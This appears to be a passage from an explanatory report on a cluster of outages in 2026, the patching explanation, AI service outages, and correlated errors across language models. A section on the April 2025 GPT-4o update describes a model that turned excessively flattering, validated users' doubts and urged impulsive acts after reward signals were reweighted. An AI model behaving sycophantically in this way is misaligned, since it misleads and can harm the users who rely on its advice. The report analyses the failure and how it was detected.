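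L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Duffy says the equipment was sound and L3Harris configured it wrongly. The head of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, says the router worked as intended. Each has an interest in the answer, and Duffy was also asking Congress for $50 billion to replace old equipment. All three explanations could be partly right, since a bad setting may matter only when two routers handle it differently. The FAA's root-cause analysis is still preliminary, and on 2 December Duffy said L3Harris had not yet provided its logs from the outage, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.

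Senator Maria Cantwell asked why this installation caused a disaster when 68 earlier ones had not. The earlier successes are limited evidence of safety, because if every installation had a 1% chance of starting a flood, 68 in a row would still go well about half the time. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, which at that rate would mean about 36 floods.

### The argument that patching was the common driver

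AI models have made it easier to search software for security flaws. In October they helped find two serious ones in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. On 21 October the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to patch PHP immediately or take vulnerable systems offline, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026).

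Installing more fixes raises the chance of an outage, even if engineers test each one as carefully as before. If a company installs 20 fixes a month, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious outage, it should expect one such outage about every 42 years. With 400 fixes a month, it should expect one about every two years, or about one a year if hurried testing doubles the risk of each fix. The real increase in fixes is probably less than twentyfold, since one update can repair many flaws. But Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told reporters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

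The Washington Sun reported the broadest version of the claim. Citing three people familiar with the discussions, it said that bank executives and NSA representatives had told members of Congress in closed sessions that attempts to fix AI-discovered flaws had caused the week's failures. The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости* summarises that report and quotes an unnamed congressional source, who said that organisations were installing more fixes at once than their systems could handle.

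Several officials made milder versions of the claim in public. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the disruption at JPMorgan to a sore arm after a vaccine, and Microsoft's Brad Smith warned of more trouble as companies install security updates (Phillips 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*). But Clayton told a House committee that nothing so far indicated that the outages were related, and the head of the national bank regulator called JPMorgan's outage an isolated incident. Clayton's statements are consistent if he meant only that no single fault or attacker linked the outages.

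Bank executives know more about their own systems than outsiders do, but the public has only third-hand accounts of what they said. Their explanation, that they were fixing security flaws, also makes them look better than a mistake would.

### Testing the claim case by case

The NSA's outage fits the claim well. Clayton said that some of its systems did not come back up after staff patched PHP. The agency called the work scheduled routine maintenance, which can include installing a patch. Hochstein found that this was the only outage for which anyone had explicitly reported patching.

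The claim fits Microsoft, the FAA and Workday badly. Microsoft introduced its bug in a fix, but that was in July, well before the rush to patch PHP, and published summaries of its account don't mention a security flaw. Microsoft also ruled out the use of AI tools as a cause in its full report, according to El Cronista. Patching could have played a small part if the maintenance that took servers offline was security work, but that isn't clear from the summaries. The FAA's contractor was replacing a telephone line. Workday's trouble came from its disaster recovery site, which is meant to take over if the main one fails.

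The other three cases are unresolved. Apple's internal update might have contained security fixes. JPMorgan's bug might have come from a patch, as Bessent's comparison implies, but the bank mentioned only a bug in its statement. United has not explained its outage in detail.

Patching therefore caused at least one of the seven outages and, if the stated causes are right, at most four. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that experts blamed most of the failures on attempts to fix flaws discovered by AI. That would be true only if patching caused all three of the open cases. The two investigations that have published more since Hochstein's review, at Microsoft and the FAA, both point to other causes.

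The wider claim that routine changes caused the outages fits better. Microsoft, the FAA, the NSA and Apple all had problems after changing something. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) lists maintenance among the weaknesses the failures shared, though it considers them separate events. But organisations change their systems every week, so routine changes would explain why so many failed in this particular week only if organisations had made more changes than usual, or riskier ones.

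### Why independent outages cluster

People tend to expect independent events to be spread out evenly, but that would require each event to somehow avoid the others. If outages are independent and happen at a constant average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of m outages in six days, the chance of exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Suppose outages large enough for national news happen twice every six days on average, or about 122 times a year. About 14% of six-day periods would have none, and another 14% would have four or more. The chance of seven or more in a given period is about 0.45%, but a year contains about 61 such periods, so seven or more should occur in one period by coincidence every three or four years.

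The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate, and no public record establishes what the rate really is.

| Average outages in six days | Outages a year | Chance of seven or more in a given six days | Average wait for a period this bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 8 in 100,000 | About 200 years |
| 2 | 122 | 0.45% | 3.6 years |
| 3 | 183 | 3.4% | Six months |

These waits come from dividing the calendar into fixed blocks of six days, but people chose 12 to 17 November after noticing a bad run. At an average of two outages per six days, the chance of finding seven in some six-day period during a year rises from about 24% with fixed blocks to roughly 50% if the period may begin on any date. CityNews chose a longer period that included Google's failure of 20 October, and more freedom to choose the dates makes a cluster easier to find.

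Counting also gives a half-hour fault at an airline the same weight as a day without email. The ground stop was only the third nationwide one in 25 years, and its timing, a day after Microsoft's outage, seems more remarkable than the count of seven, but an outage at many other companies could have produced a similar pair. If 20 organisations each have one outage a year as large as Microsoft's, the chance that at least one falls on the day of the ground stop, the day before or the day after is about 15%. A coincidence of this kind happened in 2024, when an Azure region failed the day before CrowdStrike released its faulty file.

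### How press attention makes a cluster look larger

After Microsoft's outage and the ground stop, newspapers had a reason to report smaller faults. United's problem affected fewer than 150 flights, by Deutscher's account, and Marriott's affected sign-ins to its website and app. Perhaps neither would have made the national news in a quieter week.

Suppose that ten noticeable outages happen every six days and newspapers normally report one in five of them. Readers then hear of two on average, and the chance of hearing of seven or more is 0.45%. If newspapers begin to report half of them, readers hear of five on average, and the chance of seven or more rises to about 24%. A reported cluster of that size becomes about 50 times as likely, although outages are no more frequent.

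Readers can also mistake one failure for several. JPMorgan's fault delayed payments at other banks, so customers also saw problems at Wells Fargo and Bank of America. Microsoft's outage cut off email at Canadian hospitals and transit agencies and disrupted some British police forces. These organisations had all lost a shared dependency, so their disruptions are not evidence of additional independent faults.

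John Herrman of New York magazine, quoted by Mathis, said the week was probably a "lumpy coincidence", and this is the better reading of the evidence so far. The stated causes differ, and the calculation shows that chance could produce such a week at plausible outage rates. But coincidence and patching could both have contributed. AI-driven patching could have doubled the average rate, from one outage every six days to two. A week like this would then be about 50 times as likely, although about half of all outages would still be unrelated to patching.

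### What record would settle the question

A useful record would cover every outage above a fixed size, such as a million customers without service for an hour, reported or not. It would have to begin before AI models started finding flaws in large numbers, so that researchers could compare the rates. One month of data would not be enough to show a change. If the average rises from 10 outages a month to 15, the first month might have 15, but at the old rate a month would have 15 or more by chance about 8% of the time. Over six months, the old rate would produce about 60 outages, and the chance of 90 or more would be less than 1 in 1,000.

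For each outage, the record would need to include the last change before it, whether that change fixed a security flaw, how people found the flaw and how long engineers tested the fix. It would also need to include patches that caused no trouble. If staff installed patches on the day of 30% of outages, but also on 30% of all days, the overlap would not be evidence that patches caused the outages.

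Researchers could use the PHP flaws for a more direct test by comparing organisations that had to patch PHP after 21 October with similar ones that did not use it. If hurried patching caused the increase in outages, it should have occurred mainly in organisations that used PHP, and mostly in the days after each one installed its patches. A similar increase in both groups would suggest another explanation, such as heavier traffic or closer reporting.

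Regulators are examining some of the cases. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, plans a detailed review of JPMorgan's outage, and Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. Their findings could settle whether a patch caused JPMorgan's bug and how much of the flood came from Amarillo. Measuring the effect of patching on the overall rate of outages, however, would require comparable records from hundreds of organisations.

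## What happens when a shared AI service stops or a bad version is released

Hochstein lists two incidents at Anthropic on 13 November 2026, the day of the ground stop. Many remedies for cloud failures also apply to outages at AI providers, but they help less with a faulty model version, which the provider may take days or weeks to notice.

### Counting AI outages

Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report trouble with online services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million US reports about four AI services and two cloud platforms from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service's reports for that day exceeded ten times its daily median for the whole 471-day period.

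Ookla counted six disruption days across the four AI services in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and OpenAI's ChatGPT for two. If two services failed on the same date, Ookla counted two days.

This definition exaggerates the rise for a fast-growing service. Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 195 days into the period, which pulled its median down to the level of a quiet day in later months. If user growth then raised Claude's reports on an ordinary day to five times the median, a fault that slightly more than doubled them would count as a disruption, whereas a service with steady numbers would need a tenfold jump. Since Claude had so few early reports, the other three services probably had most of the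 six disruption days in early 2025. They had 12 a year later, so the increase without Claude is closer to twofold than eightfold.

Some of the increase in problem reports about Claude probably reflects an actual increase in failures. Reports nearly tripled between February and March 2026, and user growth alone would explain that only if the number of users had also nearly tripled in a month. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) also records a network fault in late March that took nearly ten hours to resolve.

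The split does not rank the services by reliability either. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in early 2026, but it had four of the five days with the most reports for any AI service in the whole period, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025. NoCode.tech's *User-Reported AI Disruptions Surged 8.5× in a Year* points out that the count does not measure uptime. The count also misses failures that no person sees, such as failed requests from a program that runs overnight, yet such automated work may depend on the model most.

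### When the model works but users cannot reach it

On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API (which other companies' software uses to send requests) had errors for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traces the failure to routine network maintenance at an infrastructure supplier. The supplier's maintenance system mistakenly extended the work to devices that carried traffic in and out of its regions, and removed some of the routes. Requests between OpenAI's services and the systems they relied on then failed or timed out.

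The errors began at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, and about an hour later OpenAI's engineers started moving traffic out of the affected region. The supplier restored the region's network by about 11:26 a.m. The supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, then switched on in other regions and dropped traffic there. Service recovered at about 2:26 p.m., after the supplier lifted the protections that affected critical systems.

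Other OpenAI outages of 2026 also began outside the model:

- **20 April.** A brief fault overloaded the system that authorises ChatGPT requests, and automatic retries made the overload worse. OpenAI (2026) took an hour and 42 minutes to recover fully.
- **21 July.** New logins failed twice after a supplier's unintended maintenance, but OpenAI (2026) reports that people who were already signed in could keep using ChatGPT.
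- **25 July.** Engineers rolled back a bad configuration, and about an hour and a half later an automated system installed it again. OpenAI (2026) found a bug in the mechanism that should have blocked it.

For faults like these, a customer needs only another way to reach the same model. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests using an alternative host, which helps only if the two hosts do not share a network or cloud. In Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), the analyst Luke Kehoe argues that businesses are now exposed to failures in both the cloud and the AI provider's own systems. If the cloud works 99.9% of the time and the provider's systems work 99.5% of the time, independently of each other, the service is down for about 52 hours a year, compared with about nine for the cloud alone.

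### Three chatbots on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages. Walker (*Widespread AI outage underway*, 2026) noted that outages are common but it is unusual for all three to fail at once. The times below come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ChannelNews' *AI Outage* and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which copies Anthropic's status log.

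| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended | Company's stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 (first log entry) | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 13:30 | After about 3½ hours for some services | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

ChatGPT drew more than 340,000 Downdetector reports worldwide, its most in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Some lists of the services that failed include Gemini, among them the AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). Google never confirmed a general Gemini outage, though one of its status pages listed a problem with newly created API keys.

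CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the three outages were a coincidence or came from a hidden shared dependency, and nobody has confirmed a common cause.

Three services can have trouble on the same day by chance more often than one might expect. OpenAI published reports on at least five disruptions in July 2026, or about one day in six. If Claude and Grok had disruptions as often, and independently, all three would have one on the same day about once in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 days. Most of those disruptions would be smaller, and many would not overlap.

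The timing of Claude's and Grok's failures is harder to explain by chance. If two services each have an outage at a random time on the same day, the chance that the outages begin within ten minutes of each other is about 1 in 70. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which copies Anthropic's updates, reports that several versions of Claude also failed together. This fits a fault in shared equipment better than a fault in a single model's weights.

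SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis outage affected other companies too. If Anthropic was one of them, that would explain the timing of Claude's failure, but Xinhua found no public confirmation of any link. A shared cause for Claude and Grok is therefore plausible but unproven. ChatGPT's failure began more than an hour later and looks separate.

The outages also spread to at least one company that used models from several providers. Cursor, a coding tool, blamed its problems that day on the failures of Grok and Claude.

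### Whether switching users could overload the next provider

How much extra load stranded users would put on rival providers depends on the size of the one that failed. Suppose it normally handles a share s of all requests, and a fraction f of its requests move to rivals in proportion to their size. The load on each rival then rises by

f × s / (1 − s).

If a provider with half the market fails and 40% of its requests move to rivals, each rival's load rises by 40%. The rise is only 10% if the failed provider had a fifth of the market. Rivals with 20% spare capacity could absorb the 10% rise but not the 40% one.

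The evidence so far does not establish that users switching from a failed AI service have overloaded a rival. International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?* reports more activity at Claude, Gemini and Copilot during a ChatGPT outage, but no overload. The order of events on 3 September would fit this explanation, since ChatGPT failed after the other two, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. Such an error can cause an overload without any new users. For example, on 14 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) accidentally sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too small a part of its capacity, and many requests failed.

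ChatGPT can also run out of capacity, as it did on 30 July. OpenAI (2026) attributed the shortage to the amount of processing that some conversations needed. A large enough surge of new users could presumably cause a shortage too.

Error messages are poor evidence that users of a failed AI service have surged to another. On the evening of 2 June, hours after a Claude outage began, OpenAI's coding tool Codex rejected requests with code 429, which normally means a customer has sent too many. OpenAI (2026) describes these rejections as incorrect, though someone could easily have taken them as a sign of a rush of users from Claude.

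Unlike a power line, an AI provider can refuse extra load by turning away new users while it keeps serving existing customers. Switching to another model also takes work, because it may answer the same request differently. Thoughtworks advises companies to test each model they might switch to, and warns that automatic switching makes their systems more complex.

Automatic switching would also make a cascade more likely if it became common. It is a sensible precaution for each company, but thousands of programs could move to the same rival within seconds and overload it. Google's London customers had a similar problem when they all looked for capacity in the two working zones. A backup provider is reliable in an emergency only if it has reserved capacity for the customers who plan to use it.

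### A faulty update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), writing under the same title, compared OpenAI's account to a good outage report, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

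OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

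Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the result even when neither signal is faulty.

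OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's A/B test was similar to the staged rollout that CrowdStrike should have used, but it could not expose the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the same kind of feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. Ratings from users who enjoyed the flattery would have improved the test results. A larger test group would not have solved this, because OpenAI needed a measure that did not depend on whether users liked the answer.

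The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that users complained about the model's tone before OpenAI withdrew it. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the effect, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for about five days. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement, though not all of them would have used the updated model.

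OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy, which should catch this fault if it returns. It has also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when other measurements look good. To keep that promise, managers will have to trust a few testers' doubts over favourable data, which they declined to do in April.

### Bugs that made only some answers worse

In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the bugs to the systems that run the model, rather than to its training.

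The first bug, on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one misdirected message. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had much more trouble than others.

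The other two bugs arrived in late August and affected how the model chose tokens, the words or parts of words that it produces one at a time. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other came from a fast method for finding the most likely next token, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until Anthropic removed the workaround, because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same request could then succeed once and fail the next time.

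Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and three overlapping bugs produced a confusing mix of symptoms.

The first bug was much harder to detect than the fault in CrowdStrike's file, which a test on one computer would have revealed. Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad, and half of misdirected requests get a bad answer. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, the share of bad answers rises only to 5.36%. An engineer would need to grade about 60,000 answers from before the change and 60,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If 16% of requests are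 misdirected, the share rises to 12.2%, and about 230 answers from each period would be enough.

| | CrowdStrike file, 2024 | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Claude routing bug, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users saw | A crashed computer | More flattering answers | Worse answers to some requests |
| Time before withdrawal or repair began | 78 minutes | About four days | 30 days |
| Time to finish the repair | More than a week, largely by hand | About 24 hours, from the centre | Another 12 to 14 days, from the centre |

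Once the AI companies had found the faults, they could correct them without visiting customers, but they could not withdraw the answers that people had already acted on. If a company makes 1,000 decisions a day with a model's help, and a fault makes 1% of them wrong, the company will make 300 wrong decisions in 30 days. Staff would then have to search through all 30,000 decisions to find the wrong ones, because nothing marks them.

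Using another host would have helped with Anthropic's bugs. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted on Amazon's service, compared with 16% in the worst hour on Anthropic's own, and the other two bugs did not affect outside hosts. Using another host would not help with a fault like GPT-4o's, which was in the model's training, if that host had installed the same update.

### What depends on these services now

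An organization can use AI in its daily work even if none of its processes would stop when the AI failed. Suppose a model at one hospital drafts doctors' notes, and a model at another sorts patients' messages by urgency before any nurse reads them. If both models become unavailable, doctors at the first hospital type their own notes, while urgent messages at the second wait unread. A survey of whether hospitals use AI would count both hospitals the same way.

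Thoughtworks calls AI critical infrastructure and lists what happens when a provider fails: programmers work more slowly, automated customer support stops answering and waiting times rise, and processes that use a model to analyse text stop. Only the last of these halts work completely, and Thoughtworks does not say how many companies would be affected that way. It also advises companies on technology, so it has some interest in making the problem sound urgent. During OpenAI's outage of 23 July, University of Colorado Boulder's *Service Restored* (2026) told users to wait a few minutes and try again. That advice suits people who use a chatbot occasionally, but not a hospital that cannot sort its messages without the model.

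The failures of 3 September were a rough test of how much depended on three of the best-known AI services. Xinhua, ChannelNews and International Business Times describe people losing access to chatbots and coding tools, and don't mention grounded flights or closed hospital wards. These reports are weak evidence that critical services were safe, because the worst overlap between the outages was short and an organisation might not tell reporters that an internal system had stopped. Some organisations may also depend on a model through another company's product, as Cursor's customers did.

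The UK's list of critical suppliers to finance includes no specialist AI developers, but this may only be because regulators began with cloud companies. A bank's contracts with AI developers would not be enough to judge how much it depends on them either, because they would not show which of its processes could continue without a model.

Current evidence suggests that losing a major AI service for a few hours mostly delays work. It probably does less harm than losing a large cloud region, which can stop payments and AI services at the same time. A bad version that ran unnoticed for a month could do more damage, particularly where people act on its answers without checking them. After the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, OpenAI acknowledged that many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Its account does not include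 an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

A company can switch the model off for an afternoon to find out which of its processes would stop without it. It could test how well it would cope with a bad version by planting wrong answers among the model's real ones in a controlled trial and counting how many its staff catch.

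## Why different AI models make the same mistakes

A company that buys from two AI providers can keep working when one has an outage, and a fault like GPT-4o's flattery would probably affect only one of its models. But both models may give the same wrong answer to a question, even if their providers share no code, weights or cloud. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several people write separate versions of each one.

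### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate programmers each write a version of the same program from one specification. A computer then runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The vote gives the most protection if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

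Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, they would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

The students had not copied from each other, but they had trouble with the same parts of the problem. One mistake was to compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change the result when a computer rounds its numbers.

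Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make separately written versions of a program fail together more often than independence would predict. Suppose that 99% of inputs are so easy that no version fails on them, and that each version has a 10% chance of failing on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. But two versions fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

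Majority voting was still worthwhile. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a vote among three of the programs, picked at random, would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one in a million. Supporters of the method objected that professional teams working under stricter rules would produce more varied programs, and an experiment with students could not rule that out.

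### Measuring shared errors

Counting how often two AI models agree is a poor test of whether they share errors. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions because both are right. Researchers therefore look only at the errors, in two ways.

Error correlation, written rho, measures whether two models go wrong on the same questions. Each model gets a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, and rho is the correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always go wrong together. For two models that each have an error rate of p,

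P(both wrong) = p² + rho × p × (1 − p).

If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, both are wrong on 1% of questions when rho, the correlation between their errors, is 0, on 4.6% when it is 0.4, and on 10% when it is 1. Rho can be used without the beta-factor model's assumption that a shared cause makes everything fail at once.

The other measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, because if the answers differ, the user can tell that at least one of them is wrong.

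### What 350 models got wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the second measure on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | If models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |

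Chance agreement is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten possible answers instead of four. The 42% agreement there was more than three times the chance rate, so it is arguably the more striking result. Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of pairs on Helm, agreed more often than chance.

Even independent errors would match more often than random picking predicts, because test writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. If 70% of the models that err choose one of three wrong answers, and 15% choose each of the other two, then two models that err independently would agree 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of the time, not far below the 60% on Helm.

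In the study's Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the study's regression predicts about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points on Helm and about seven on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture adds another eight. When both models are wrong, the best models from two companies may therefore give the same answer more often than two mediocre models from one company, though they make far fewer errors in total.

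Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this pattern. If two good models both answer a question correctly but the key is wrong, both are marked wrong and seem to share an error. If the key is wrong for 2% of questions, those questions make up about 5% of the apparent errors for a model that misses 40% of the test, but up to 20% for a model that misses 10%.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. For comparison, two models from Meta's Llama family, one built on the other, agreed on 97% of their shared errors. A buyer who saw only the company names would have thought the Google and Writer models were a diverse pair.

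### Where the shared errors come from

Some problems are harder than others for AI models, as they were for the students' programs. Models also have several things in common that the students did not.

Most large models learn from much the same text on the public internet. If a false belief is common in that text and corrections are rare, models from different companies are likely to repeat it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) lists this shared training text as a possible cause, along with similar network designs and similar training on human feedback, but does not test the three separately.

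Some products also start from the same base model. A company can take a model whose weights another developer has published, train it a little further and sell it under a new name.

Developers also train models on other models' output. UltraFeedback, a public dataset for training chatbots, contains answers from many models, scored by GPT-4. If GPT-4 scores a wrong answer highly because it would make the same mistake, a model trained on those scores may learn the mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had given the same wrong answers itself.

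The best experimental evidence concerns preference training, which teaches a model to give the kind of answer that people, or another model, preferred in earlier comparisons. Begin, Gho and colleagues tested its effect in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), using Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this stage. In the version with 8 billion weights, preference training raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. In the version with 70 billion weights, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75, while accuracy improved from 68% to 78%.

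Copies of a model differ in their answers only because the software picks each word partly at random. Preference training reduces this variation. Similar training at different companies might also lead their models to give more similar answers, but these experiments compared each model only with itself.

### How many independent models a group is worth

If ten models share many of their errors, a user would like to know how many fully independent models would give as much protection. Suppose that N models each estimate a number, that their errors all have variance V, and that every pair has correlation rho. The error of their average then has variance

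V × (1 + (N − 1) × rho) / N.

For M independent models the variance would be V / M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of independent models:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × rho).

Begin and colleagues used this formula to study AI agents that trade in a prediction market, where prices combine the traders' beliefs. They tested four small open models on questions about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so ten copies are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4 independent models. The correlation between different models was 0.40, so ten different models would be worth 2.2 independent ones.

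| Models in the group | Independent (rho = 0) | All different (rho = 0.40) | Copies of one model (rho = 0.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Two different models are therefore worth slightly more than ten copies of one. The effective number of models in a group cannot exceed 1 / rho, however large the group is, so the first few models provide most of the benefit.

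The market results agree with the formula. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were right on 66% to 70% of questions, no better than the 70% for a single copy. The correlation between copies varied widely by model, from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral, which the averages don't show.

The exact values would probably differ in other settings. Models trained on the same text are most likely to share errors on questions about misconceptions, and the largest model in the study had 70 billion weights. The formula also describes an average of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to a yes-or-no vote.

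### Predicting which models fail together

If company names are a poor guide, buyers need another way to find models that fail separately. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried comparing what the models write. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then used a file-compression program, which finds repeated patterns, to measure how different each pair of models' answers were.

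If C(x) is the compressed size of one text and C(xy) that of two texts joined together, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

Suppose two texts each compress to 1,000 bytes. If they compress to 1,300 bytes together, they share many patterns and the distance between them is 0.3. If they compress to 1,900 bytes together, the distance is 0.9. Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on scrambled copies of the texts to remove the part of the distance that came only from how often each character appeared.

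They then gave the models ten separate benchmarks and counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. Some wrong answers are more popular than others, so they estimated each one's popularity from the other 36 models and used it to calculate how much agreement to expect by chance. This is a stricter test than assuming that models pick wrong answers at random. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike.

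However, the excess barely varied with how similar the models' answers were in meaning. It was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart. Two models can evidently express different ideas in an open-ended answer and still get the same exam questions wrong.

Compression predicts shared failure only weakly, though. After allowing for accuracy and meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval included zero on six. Compression could help a buyer shortlist candidates from dozens of models, but it is little help in judging any one pair. It is also unclear whether making a model write differently would make it fail differently.

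### Whether shared errors reach people

Including people in a group of AI models might protect the group from the models' shared mistakes, if the people don't adopt them. Spiro examined this using questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each forecast's error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. The correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

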